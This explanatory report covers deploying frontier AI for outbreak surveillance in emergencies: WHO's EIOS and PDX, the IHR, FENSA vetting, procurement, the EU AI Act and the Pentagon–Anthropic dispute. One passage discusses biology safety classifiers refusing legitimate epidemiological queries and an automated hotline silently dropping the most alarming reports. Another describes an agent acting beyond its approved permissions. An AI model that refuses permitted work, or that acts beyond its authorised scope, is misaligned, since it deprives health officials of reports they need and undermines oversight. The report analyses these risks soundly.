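# Deploying advanced AI for disease surveillance in humanitarian emergencies: pressure, authorisation and liability

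## How outbreaks are detected and where AI fits in

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health information so that authorities can act on it. Humanitarian emergencies, such as wars, floods and famines, make surveillance both more necessary and more difficult. Families crowd into camps with poor water and sanitation, vaccination stops, and the clinics that would normally report unusual illness may have closed. The World Health Organization's operational guide *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022) gives three to ten days as the standard for setting up an early warning system, or strengthening an existing one, in a sudden emergency.

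Governments, WHO and aid funders hope that advanced AI can shorten the time between the first cases and the response. They have in mind frontier AI systems, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, together with the software through which people use them. Epidemiologists have used software to scan the news for years, but the newer systems could do much more of the work, and one of them might cause harm by doing something that nobody who approved it intended. Who is responsible for that harm would depend partly on where in the surveillance process the AI is used and who already has duties there.

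### One report, from first call to response

A report of a possible outbreak can start with a nurse in a village clinic or, as in a worked example in WHO's guide, with a community health worker who contacts a hotline. The worker in the example reports that four adults in two neighbouring households have died within three days, all with acute watery diarrhoea. They belonged to a recently displaced community living in crowded tents without enough safe water, in a settlement that has doubled in size in a month.

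The district surveillance officer now has a signal, which is a report or pattern that may indicate an outbreak and that nobody has yet verified. So the officer verifies it: calls the health worker back, looks for a second source or sends someone to the settlement, and throws out hoaxes, false rumours and data errors. A signal that survives this becomes an "event" in WHO's vocabulary. (Vocabulary varies. The Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response strategy, which many African countries follow, uses "alert" for the first unverified sign, while WHO's guide keeps that word for a verified threat that needs action. Two officials can easily talk past each other.)

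The district team then assesses the risk by working out what the hazard probably is, who may have been exposed and what in the surroundings could make things worse. The team suspects cholera. The disease circulates in the host population, but the displaced community has had no outbreak in five years and no vaccination campaign, so it probably has little immunity. The team judges that more deaths are likely, that neighbouring settlements are in danger and that the local clinics could not cope. After a few hours, it rates the risk as high. The event is now an alert, and the response begins. Investigators look for further cases, and agencies bring in clean water, treatment and possibly vaccine.

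Rating every signal as high risk would be no safer. Many emergency networks pass on 100 or more signals a week, and WHO warns that a team would overwhelm its own response if it called half of them severe. Public fear also causes harm. After a plague outbreak was declared in Surat, India, in 1994, with 197 cases and 54 deaths, half a million people fled their homes within a week, and health professionals left too.

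The health worker's call is an example of event-based surveillance, which looks for outbreaks in unstructured reports such as news, rumours and messages from health workers. Indicator-based surveillance uses counts. Clinics report how many patients met a standard definition of, say, suspected measles, and a number above a preset threshold triggers a signal. Counts are easy to compare from week to week, but they require an open clinic, staff with time to fill in the form and a disease that is already on the reporting list. Event-based surveillance can detect an unfamiliar illness in a place with no clinic, but it also picks up far more false or irrelevant reports. Emergency teams need both, and WHO lists neglecting event-based surveillance as a common mistake.

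Electronic tools already compare counts with thresholds, which takes only arithmetic. Reading the incoming information is harder because there is too much for people to get through. WHO's *Health Emergency Information and Risk Assessment* (2018) put the organisation's monthly intake at 500,000 pieces of information. Automated filters and manual screening reduced these to 5,000 signals, staff investigated 300 events, and 10 reached a risk assessment, or one for every 50,000 items received. The intake has grown a great deal since, but the proportions help to explain the appeal of AI. The first stage removes 99% of the material, so better software saves the most labour there, but that is also where it could most easily discard an important report.

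### What states and WHO owe each other

A district team answers to its ministry of health, which has duties towards the rest of the world under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the treaty rules on how states and WHO report, verify and respond to health threats. The IHR bind 196 countries, according to WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*. The articles cited below are from the amended text that accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

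Under Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, a state must assess events on its territory with a decision instrument, a flowchart of questions about how serious and unusual an event is and how likely it is to cross borders. If the event may amount to an international emergency, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the information. It must then keep sending WHO available information, including laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths. An outbreak can spread for weeks without triggering the 24-hour deadline if nobody assesses it, although Article 5 separately obliges states to build and maintain the capacity to detect such events. Earlier detection therefore brings forward the duty to notify.

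Article 9 allows WHO to take account of reports from sources other than the ministry, such as newspapers, radio stations or aid groups, without waiting for the ministry to report. WHO must assess such a report and pass it to the state concerned, and before acting on it must consult that state and try to obtain verification. Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to reply to or acknowledge the request and to provide the public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the state declines and the risk is grave enough, WHO "should" ("may" before the 2024 amendments) share what it knows with other states, taking the first state's views into account.

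On a plain reading of Article 9, something that AI software picks out of a radio broadcast is another unofficial report. Even if the software gave it a high confidence score, WHO would still have to assess it and approach the state before acting on it.

The most serious formal step is declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the IHR define as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one after consulting the affected state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the decision still goes through the committee procedure, so the state cannot veto a declaration. WHO most recently declared a PHEIC in May 2026,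 over Ebola.

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It covers only communicable diseases, and a PHEIC has to meet four further conditions to qualify:

- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
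- it requires rapid, equitable and coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

A high risk of the first three conditions is enough, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before any of them has occurred. Forecasts, including those from AI, could therefore carry some weight in the decision. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, and WHO counts 182 of the 196 States Parties as bound by the new text. Most of the rest, including the United States, rejected it.

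### EIOS and PDX

Two WHO platforms already use AI in this process. The older one, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), scans public sources for signals. Its development dates to 2017, according to *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, a copy of WHO's launch announcement published by EMPHNET, a public health network. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organisations and networks used it, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. EIOS collects hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of sources and tags each one by topic and place so that analysts can filter them. In Ghana, analysts from the health service, the veterinary and environmental authorities, the disaster agency and WHO's country office share one workspace.

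Several organisations are involved in building, running and using the platform, which will matter if something goes wrong. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, built the core with WHO. WHO's *Collaboration* explains that a private vendor, Adappt.ai, is gradually taking over maintenance, operation and further development. WHO provides the system as a service, and national teams decide what to do with the results.

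EIOS (2025) reported in its November newsletter that users received version 2.0 at the end of September and that the official launch followed in Berlin on 13 October. WHO advertises the new version as including AI, but it is hard to tell how much AI analysts use every day, because WHO has left the advanced analysis functions to later releases and describes much of the rest as work in progress. The projects include a relevance score that moves irrelevant articles down the list, summaries of clusters of articles, alerts about unusual patterns, and searches in ordinary language using large language models. Another project transcribes radio broadcasts, and it may prove the most useful for humanitarian work because a displaced community with no internet connection may still have a local radio station.

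WHO's regional office for Africa launched a newer system, the Preparedness Data Exchange (PDX), in Nairobi on 3 March 2026. PDX estimates where conditions favour an outbreak and how ready a country is for one, whereas EIOS looks for reports of things that may already be happening. According to WHO Africa's *From data to decisions*, PDX combines risk scores for all kinds of hazard, countries' progress on the capacities that the IHR require, the readiness of primary care, climate and workforce data, laboratory trends, information from emergency operations and media tracking. For Ebola, the WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026) adds bushmeat trading, deforestation, population movement and past spillovers from animals. The foundation plainly admits that PDX cannot diagnose an outbreak, which still takes a laboratory. This admission deserves some weight because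 the foundation raises money for WHO and writes about PDX with enthusiasm.

PDX also contains an AI assistant that answers health officials' plain-language questions from WHO's validated datasets and cites its sources. WHO Africa insists that epidemiologists "remain central to interpretation". The regional office wants to extend PDX to all 47 of its member states, and the foundation says the main obstacles are the need for money, AI engineers and cloud storage.

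### How much the AI does unaided

People use "AI for surveillance" to mean quite different things. For questions of approval and blame, it is most useful to sort them by how much the software does before a person steps in.

Sorting reports is the use of AI that leaves the most to people. Between June and October 2023, South Korea's disease control agency used EIOS to screen nearly 100,000 media articles and found 425 events, according to the EIOS newsletter. Software can reduce the number of articles, and people then read and judge those that remain. The typical failure is a missed report, which is hard to notice because nobody reads the discarded articles. A team would have to read a sample of them to check for missed reports.

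Tools that answer questions about data, such as the PDX assistant, go further, because the official reads only the software's conclusion and not the reports behind it. A wrong conclusion may end up in a briefing and then influence a decision about where to send a laboratory team. Citations help if somebody checks them. But even an answer with accurate citations can leave out a dataset that contradicts it, and the official has little time to look for one during an outbreak.

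An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as querying databases or sending messages, as well as producing text. With the right permissions, an agent on the cholera hotline could message the health worker for details, log the event, assign a risk level and write to the ministry before the district officer came on shift, which could avoid a night's delay. But officials can't simply ignore an agent's bad action as they could an assistant's bad answer. Someone has to undo it, and a message that has reached a frightened community is hard to take back. WHO's descriptions of EIOS and PDX cover sorting and answering, and do not present either platform as an agent.

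That could change without a new model. If an administrator let the PDX assistant send its answers directly to district teams, it would become an agent, and whoever had approved it as a question-answering tool might never hear about the change. WHO's 2022 guide already cautioned against relying too heavily on automated analysis, and it was referring to much simpler software that flags an outbreak when a count crosses a threshold. WHO wanted people with epidemiological training and local knowledge to interpret even those results.

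### Four legal terms

When a system does cause harm, four words come up constantly, and people often treat them as interchangeable.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, correct it and face consequences for it, whether or not money is owed. For example, if pupils get lost on a school trip, the head teacher has to explain what happened to the parents and change the rules for the next trip, and may lose their job, even if every child comes home unhurt and nobody is owed compensation.

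Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. A supermarket leaves a spill on the floor, a customer slips and breaks a wrist, and a court orders the supermarket to pay for the treatment and the lost wages.

Legal immunity stops a court from hearing a claim. For example, if a foreign diplomat reverses into a parked car, a local court generally cannot hear a claim for the damage, even if the diplomat was at fault, unless the diplomat's government waives immunity. The UN and its agencies have their own immunity.

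Indemnity is a promise by one party to pay the losses or legal claims that fall on another. For example, a couple hiring a village hall for their wedding might sign a form agreeing to cover any claim a guest brings against the owner. If a guest then trips on a loose step and sues the owner, the couple pay.

All four can apply to a single mistake. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports cholera in a market town, the authorities close the market and a trader loses a month's income. The health minister may have to explain the closure to parliament (accountability). A court may find that the software company owes the trader money (liability), and a contract may require the ministry to reimburse the company (indemnity). If WHO supplied the system, WHO's immunity may protect it from claims in that court, however large its part in the mistake.

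## How a request becomes a deployment: who must approve it

An AI system for outbreak work needs approval from several people and bodies between the first request and daily operation. This sequence of approvals is called the authorisation chain. Most of these approvers examine only one aspect of the deployment. WHO's staff may look into the company, while the developer worries that somebody will misuse its model. It may be nobody's formal job to check that the system can recognise cholera in a hurried text message.

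Suppose the health ministry in the cholera example wants a frontier AI system to read every message that reaches its hotline, ask the sender for missing details and draft alerts for the district officer. The ministry asks WHO's country office for help. An American developer hears about the plan and offers free usage credits and two engineers for six months.

### The request and the host state's consent

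The rules depend on who makes the request. If the ministry buys the system itself, national law on purchasing and data applies. If WHO takes on the project, its internal rules apply as well. Africa CDC, a public health agency, answers to the African Union, and a relief body such as UNICEF follows UN rules. Donors often start projects, as the Gates Foundation does through its partnerships with AI developers, but funding a project doesn't give a donor the authority to deploy it in another country.

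The host state has to agree. UN General Assembly resolution 46/182 of 1991, which still governs UN humanitarian coordination, provides that agencies should give assistance with the consent of the affected country and, in principle, after that country has appealed for it. WHO has more freedom with public material. Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets it consider unofficial reports, so EIOS can scan a country's newspapers without the government's permission. The hotline does need permission, because its messages belong to the ministry's reporting system and may name patients.

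A government's consent can cover less than it appears to. During an outbreak, a ministry might sign a general letter welcoming "digital support" and later discover that patients' details are going to a server abroad. If an armed group controls the district where people are falling ill, the government's signature provides a legal basis but no access to the clinics.

### How WHO vets a company

WHO has to follow the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (FENSA, 2016) whenever it works with a company, charity, foundation or university, so it can't simply accept the developer's offer. The main worry behind FENSA is that outsiders, especially companies, could gain improper influence over WHO's work.

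The procedure starts with the technical unit that wants the help, in this case probably the country office's emergency team. Under WHO's internal manual, the unit must first establish that the engagement would be in WHO's interest. It then collects the company's founding documents, a list of its funders and a signed statement about any ties to tobacco or arms, and writes a concept note setting out who will do what. A FENSA "focal point" carries out a simplified check. If the focal point thinks the risk is high, for example because of a conflict of interest, the proposal may go to the specialised Due Diligence and Non-State Actors Unit for a fuller check.

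Both only make recommendations. The manager of the technical unit that proposed the engagement makes the final decision, and the same unit then runs and monitors the project. The people in this unit understand the outbreak, but they are also the people who most want the system. WHO's member states supervise indirectly, through an annual report to the Executive Board and access to summaries of the checks.

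FENSA's due diligence is also narrower than the term suggests. Its list of risks covers conflicts of interest, undue influence, damage to WHO's reputation and mandate, and several ways a company could exploit the connection, such as whitewashing its image or gaining an advantage over competitors. The list doesn't include the risk that a model will invent a patient's symptoms. Because FENSA requires every engagement to show a clear benefit to public health, a careful manager could refuse to proceed without test results, but FENSA doesn't set a standard of accuracy or require a trial.

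An AI developer's military customers could be a bigger obstacle to WHO approval than the quality of its model. WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors (FENSA) forbids it to engage with the arms industry, and its manual requires staff to assess each engagement individually when a company receives money from that industry or works with it. Several leading AI developers have defence contracts. Selling a chatbot to a defence ministry probably doesn't make a company part of the arms industry. A partnership with a weapons manufacturer would require an individual assessment, and two WHO offices could reasonably reach different conclusions.

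In an emergency the Director-General may be flexible with these procedures. The World Health Assembly requires the Director-General to inform member states without undue delay and to justify the flexibility in the annual report. The underlying principles still apply, so WHO could shorten the paperwork for the hotline but couldn't waive the need for a public health benefit. It is less clear whether "procedures" includes firm prohibitions such as the ban on company secondments, discussed below, but a cautious lawyer would assume that those prohibitions still apply in full.

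### Why a gift gets more scrutiny than a purchase

If WHO buys the developer's credits at the normal price, its Financial Regulations and Rules govern the purchase and FENSA doesn't apply. FENSA does cover free goods and services, so an offer of free credits triggers checks that buying the same credits would not. The extra checks make some sense because a donor may want something that nobody has written down, whereas a sales contract makes plain that the seller wants payment.

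A company's gift to WHO has to meet certain conditions, and AI credits fit some of them badly. WHO can't use the gift for "normative work", which means setting policies, norms and standards, and includes gathering information for them. Using the credits to read hotline messages should be acceptable, but using leftover credits to sift the evidence for a new WHO cholera guideline would not be.

WHO must also avoid letting a programme become dependent on the company's contribution. This is hard when a hotline is built around one developer's model, because when the credits run out after six months, the ministry has to pay, rebuild the system or go back to reading the messages by hand. Another condition denies the donor any possibility of "advising, influencing, participating in, or being in command of" the running of operations. But a developer that hosts its own model can change the model's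 behaviour overnight, which is arguably influence over operations, whatever the terms of the donation agreement.

Cash from the same developer would face a stricter rule. WHO may not accept money from a company with a direct commercial interest in the outcome of the project it would fund, apart from an exception for clinical trials and product development. So the developer couldn't pay WHO to evaluate how well its own model detects outbreaks. If WHO treats credits as a gift in kind, it applies a less strict test, which is whether the public health benefit clearly outweighs the risks. A developer might therefore be able to donate credits for such an evaluation even though it couldn't donate the money to buy them.

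If the gift comes through a philanthropic foundation, a separate and lighter FENSA policy applies. WHO must check that the foundation makes its decisions independently, and can treat it as a company if business interests influence it too heavily.

FENSA is much more specific about donated medicines and other health-related products. Before accepting a large donation, WHO should see:

- sound evidence that the product is safe and works for the intended use;
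- approval by the receiving country;
- training and supervision for the people who will handle it;
- a plan for phasing out the donation;
- a system for monitoring adverse reactions, with the donor taking part.

The donation should also not create demand that nobody can meet once it ends. FENSA was written with pills in mind, and it is doubtful whether usage credits count as a "health-related product". Still, a manager who applied the list to the hotline would ask most of the questions that the general checks leave out.

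WHO does not accept secondments from companies, so the two engineers couldn't join the country office on loan. They might come as unpaid consultants who stay on the developer's payroll, in which case WHO's manual requires the hiring unit to send full details to the due diligence unit before making any arrangements. Or WHO could buy a support contract. The engineers could then do much the same work while employed by the supplier, and FENSA would not apply.

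Purchases have their own safeguards, mainly competition between suppliers and a written contract. Emergencies weaken competition. The UN's Financial Regulations and Rules let officials skip a formal tender when there is a genuine "exigency", which the UN's procurement manual defines as a compelling need that will lead to serious damage or injury if it is not met immediately. The definition excludes needs that result from poor planning. A free pilot can also undermine later competition. By the time WHO wants to buy, its staff know one system, the hotline runs on it, and the developer can present itself as the only practical supplier. FENSA lists giving a company a competitive advantage among the risks to manage, but by then the purchasing department is handling the matter.

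### UN principles and data protection

The UN system also has common principles for its own use of AI, set out in the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A committee approved them in July 2022, and the board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, endorsed them that September. UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's technology office led the drafting. The ten principles include avoiding harm, having a defined and proportionate purpose, protecting privacy and ensuring that a human can override the system.

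For the hotline, the useful principles are defined purpose and human oversight. A manager who has written down that the system "drafts alerts for the district officer" has a basis for objecting when someone proposes that it send them too. But the principles don't create a licensing office, so each organisation has to turn them into its own procedures. A team that fails to do this during an outbreak can continue without anyone's permission.

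Data protection rules have more force, at least on paper. Article 45 of the International Health Regulations requires states to keep confidential any health information about identifiable people that they receive from another state or from WHO. States may disclose and use personal data when essential to manage a public health risk, but the data must be relevant, not excessive, and kept no longer than necessary. The UN system's *Personal Data Protection and Privacy Principles* (2018) add that an organisation transferring personal data should satisfy itself that the recipient will protect the data properly.

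Sending hotline messages to a developer's servers is such a transfer. The ministry and WHO would need to know where those servers are, how long the developer keeps the messages and whether it trains future models on them. They could avoid part of the problem by removing names first, but in a small camp a description like "the midwife in the northern block" identifies someone as well as her name does.

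### When governments buy in a hurry, or compel

If the ministry buys the system itself, national procurement law probably has an exception for emergencies. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, for example, an authority may negotiate with one supplier, without advertising the contract, if extreme urgency leaves no time for the normal procedure. The authority must not have caused or been able to foresee the events behind the urgency, and it may use the exception only as far as strictly necessary. The exception would probably cover a purchase in the first weeks of an outbreak, but probably not a three-year contract signed in the eighth month.

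A supplier can still refuse to sell, and most governments could do little about it. The United States has more power because many of the leading developers are American companies. Under the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, the president can require companies to put government orders deemed necessary for national defence ahead of other work, as Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* explains. "Defence" is broad enough here that both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the Act against COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The government can no longer use the Act to requisition property because Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

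In February 2026 the US defence department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth wanted unrestricted military access to Claude. If Anthropic refused, the department would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut ties, or invoke the Act to make it adapt the model to the military's needs. Amodei refused, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones.

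The department went ahead with the supply-chain label. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results under different rules. In the summer a federal judge in California ruled that the department had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. But because the company builds restrictions into Claude, they thought the department could reasonably fear that it would stop the model from doing work the contract allowed. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

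The dispute didn't settle whether the DPA can force a developer to change a model, because the department chose the label instead. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that ambiguities in the Act help both sides. In an outbreak, an order to serve the US health authorities before other customers looks like ordinary use of the Act, since they would only be getting an existing product sooner. An order to remove a model's biology safeguards so that epidemiologists can work faster would be much more open to challenge, because it would require a different product. Two Democratic senators, Warren and Kim, objected to the threat against Anthropic in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, on the ground that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise resources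 for emergencies and national security.

The power isn't always available either. Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. During a lapse, federal agencies can't issue new contracts with a priority rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's note *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Straits Times reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* that President Trump used another part of the Act, on financial incentives, for oil production on 22 October 2026, so at least some of the powers were apparently still in force.

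WHO and the ministry can't invoke the DPA, but it could affect them. If computing capacity were short, an American priority order might put other work ahead of the hotline. The supply-chain label could also interfere with a response, because it bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, although other federal agencies may still buy them. If US troops helped fight an Ebola outbreak, as they did in Liberia in 2014, their contractors couldn't use a Claude-based surveillance tool for that work, even if every health agency there relied on it.

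### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and an assessment that they meet the Act's requirements. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and outbreak surveillance is not among them. A system that scans news reports or detects unusual numbers of cases would therefore normally not be subject to these duties.

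Small changes could make a disease surveillance system high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act. The annex covers systems that assess the health risk posed by an individual who is entering or has entered an EU country, so a tool that flagged particular travellers for Ebola screening could qualify. It also covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching medical aid or triage emergency patients. The cholera hotline appears to fall outside these categories while it only drafts alerts about outbreaks. It would very likely be high-risk if the ministry were in the EU and used the hotline's ratings to decide which caller gets an ambulance first.

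Software can also be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval under medical device law. A system that diagnoses patients from their symptoms could qualify. EU guidance on medical software excludes programs intended only for epidemiological studies or for combining data about populations, so most surveillance tools again do not qualify.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet, because the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A ministry that deploys a system during the present Ebola emergency therefore needs no exemption from these duties.

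From those dates, Article 46 will offer an emergency derogation. A national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, may allow a high-risk system into use before its developer has finished the conformity assessment, if there are exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The permission is temporary, and the developer must complete the assessment without undue delay. In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system before they have permission, as long as they request it during or after the use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. Health ministries aren't named in the rule for urgent cases, so a public health institute would have to show that it counts as a civil protection authority.

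The authority may grant the derogation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. For uses such as emergency triage, developers normally assess their own systems, so the derogation could involve more outside scrutiny than the ordinary procedure.

The EU AI Act gives international organisations no general exemption. Article 2(4) excludes them when they use AI in cooperation with the EU or its members on law enforcement and justice, provided they protect fundamental rights, but this doesn't cover disease surveillance. The Act applies to organisations located in the EU, and to those elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. WHO has a pandemic intelligence hub in Berlin, so on a plain reading the Act could cover a high-risk system that WHO operated there. It is unclear whether an authority could enforce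 the Act against WHO, because WHO has legal immunity. A system that a ministry outside Europe runs for its own district teams would normally fall outside the Act, even if the underlying model is also sold in the EU.

### The developer's decision

Even with every government's approval, the ministry needs the developer to provide access. The developer may not offer its services in the ministry's country; Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of the countries where they offer theirs. Rules against tracking people in the usage policy, the part of the contract that sets out what customers may not do, could also prohibit some disease surveillance. Counting cholera reports by district should be fine, but following patients' phones to find their contacts looks a lot like the surveillance of individuals that such rules are meant to prevent. The ministry would need to describe its intended use to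 the developer and get a written answer on whether it is allowed.

Developers also have safety frameworks that commit them to testing new models for dangerous abilities and adding protections when a model reaches a set threshold. Biological weapons are one of the main concerns. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block those that appear to help with such weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said the measures should cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics.

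Outbreak work is close to those topics. An epidemiologist may reasonably ask how long Ebola virus survives in a blood sample, or which mutations could help it to spread. Someone planning an attack could ask the same questions, and the classifier's only input is the text. A human analyst who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or ring a colleague, but an automated hotline might drop the message. If messages describing the most frightening symptoms are the most likely to trigger a refusal, the safeguard would remove the reports that the officer most needs to see. The ministry can check for this beforehand by running a few hundred old messages through the system and counting the refusals.

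Developers have responded to this with restricted access tiers, which give a vetted organisation a version with fewer blocks, usually in return for identity checks and monitoring. OpenAI said in *Preparing for Future AI Capabilities in Biology* (2025) that it was working out how to give vetted institutions access to its most helpful models for biological research. WHO would be an obvious candidate, unlike a district health office with four staff and shared passwords, though that office may be the one with the sick patients. The developer decides who qualifies, and a ministry has no obvious right of appeal.

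A ministry could avoid this link by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The developer then couldn't withdraw access or change the model without warning. It also wouldn't be monitoring for misuse or failures, so the ministry would need its own engineers to do that.

### No emergency listing for surveillance software

The safety frameworks assess whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe but, like FENSA, they do not assess whether a system works for its purpose. A model can therefore pass and still confuse cholera with food poisoning. WHO has a procedure for assessing whether medical products work for their purpose.

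WHO uses the Emergency Use Listing to assess unlicensed vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests during a public health emergency. The listing grew out of a procedure introduced during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. The disease must be serious, and existing products must not meet the need. The manufacturer submits the available data on quality, safety and performance, shows that it follows recognised manufacturing standards, and commits to finish developing the product. WHO's experts weigh the likely benefits against the risks and continue to monitor the product after it is listed. WHO listed its first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 31 December 2020.

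A listing gives UN purchasers and national regulators an assessment to rely on, but each state still decides whether to authorise use. The assessment helps most where the regulator is too small to examine the data alone, as in many countries that face humanitarian emergencies.

WHO does not appear to have an equivalent for surveillance software. The closest thing is its 2023 guidance, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, which recommends documentation, risk management and validation but doesn't lead to a list of approved products. A ministry choosing between two AI systems has to rely on the suppliers' claims, run its own tests or ask another country what happened there.

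Copying the vaccine procedure wouldn't be straightforward. A vaccine has a fixed recipe, but a developer may update a hosted model every few months. A system that works in French may also fail in Lingala. The danger depends too on what the software is allowed to do, since the same model could summarise articles in one country and send public warnings in another. A useful listing would have to name the version, the languages tested and the permissions granted, and it would lapse when any of them changed. This would be a lot of work for WHO, but less than if every ministry repeated the tests during an outbreak.

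### The person on duty

The last and least formal approval comes from the people who create the accounts, set the permissions and decide each morning whether to act on the system's output. For the hotline, these would probably be an administrator in the ministry and the district surveillance officer, neither of whom attended the meetings at which WHO and the developer agreed terms.

They can also change what those meetings approved. Like the PDX assistant, the hotline system could gain new powers through a single setting. For instance, the administrator might let it send its drafts directly so that the officer has less to do at midnight. FENSA allows a lighter check when WHO repeats an engagement, provided its nature "has remained unchanged". But somebody has to notice the new setting and decide that it counts as a change, and FENSA has no rule about software permissions. The simplest remedy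 is to list the permitted actions in the original approval and require the same manager to sign for any addition.

For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where the Act does not apply, an officer has whatever authority the ministry's procedures provide. Those procedures should also specify who can stop a running system. The table covers who can prevent it from starting.

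| Link | Who decides | Legal basis | Document | Who can stop the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Health ministry, WHO, Africa CDC or a UN relief body | The requester's mandate | Written request or project proposal | The requester, by withdrawing it |
| Host state's consent | The government, usually through the health ministry | State sovereignty, reflected in resolution 46/182; national data law | Agreement with the government, with terms on data | The government; a data-protection authority or court where national law allows |
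| Gift to WHO | Manager of the technical unit, after a recommendation from the focal point or due diligence unit | FENSA | Concept note, due diligence and risk assessment, donation agreement | That manager; more senior WHO officials |
| Purchase by WHO or the UN | Official with authority to buy | The organisation's financial regulations and rules | Contract, with a written justification if there was no tender | The official, by refusing to sign |
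| Purchase by a government | Contracting authority | National procurement law, including its emergency exception | Contract and record of the urgency | The authority; a court, if a rival supplier challenges the award |
| EU high-risk rules (Annex III uses, from 2 December 2027) | The developer, through its own assessment in most cases; the market surveillance authority for a derogation | AI Act, Articles 43 and 46 | Declaration of conformity or temporary authorisation | The market surveillance authority |
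| Developer's access decision | The developer | Contract law; the DPA may override the developer's priorities in the United States | Usage policy, safety framework and access agreement | The developer, unless the model is open-weight |
| Daily operation | The administrator and the duty officer, within limits set by their managers | Authority delegated by their employer | Operating procedure and record of permissions | The administrator, by withholding access; the managers above |

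## The case for deploying during the emergency

A ministry could easily spend weeks taking the cholera hotline through all these approvals while the outbreak keeps growing. People who want AI deployed now point to this delay. They argue that Ebola is killing people today, too few staff are left to read the reports, and useful software already exists. Withholding the software until testing is finished is also a choice that can lead to deaths, even if nobody can ever identify the victims. Since nobody can fully test an outbreak tool without an outbreak, they would rather start under supervision and learn as they go.

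Akwagyiram (2026) set out much of this case in *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor. He argued that AI is cheap enough to reduce the harm from deep cuts in Western aid. He relied mainly on Richard Hatchett, head of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Hatchett described AI tools that compare the location of cases with the areas where armed groups are fighting, so that contact tracers know where they could be in danger. Akwagyiram conceded that models produce false information and that health data raise privacy problems, and Hatchett that "we're kind of learning in real time".

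A laboratory in Kinshasa reported the outbreak on 15 May 2026, and WHO declared a PHEIC two days later. By then the virus had probably been spreading undetected for weeks, WHO said in The Spokesman-Review's *CDC to escalate Ebola response after WHO declares emergency*. The cause is the rare Bundibugyo virus, which has no approved vaccine or treatment, so the response depends heavily on finding patients and their contacts quickly. *Exhausted Health Workers in DR Congo Struggle to Keep Up* (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026) reports more than 2,200 deaths among over 4,700 cases by mid-August. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the worst Ebola epidemic in history, took almost three times as long to kill that many people.

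### WHO's 24-hour goal

In October, WHO (2026) announced a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. The goal comes from the new five-year strategy of its Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, which was created with German support in 2021.

This is much stricter than the 24-hour rule in the International Health Regulations, which counts from when a state has assessed an event. The new goal counts from when the threat appears, even if the first patient is at home with a fever and has told nobody. No surveillance system could meet that literally for a disease like Ebola, whose early symptoms resemble those of malaria, so the goal is better read as something to work towards.

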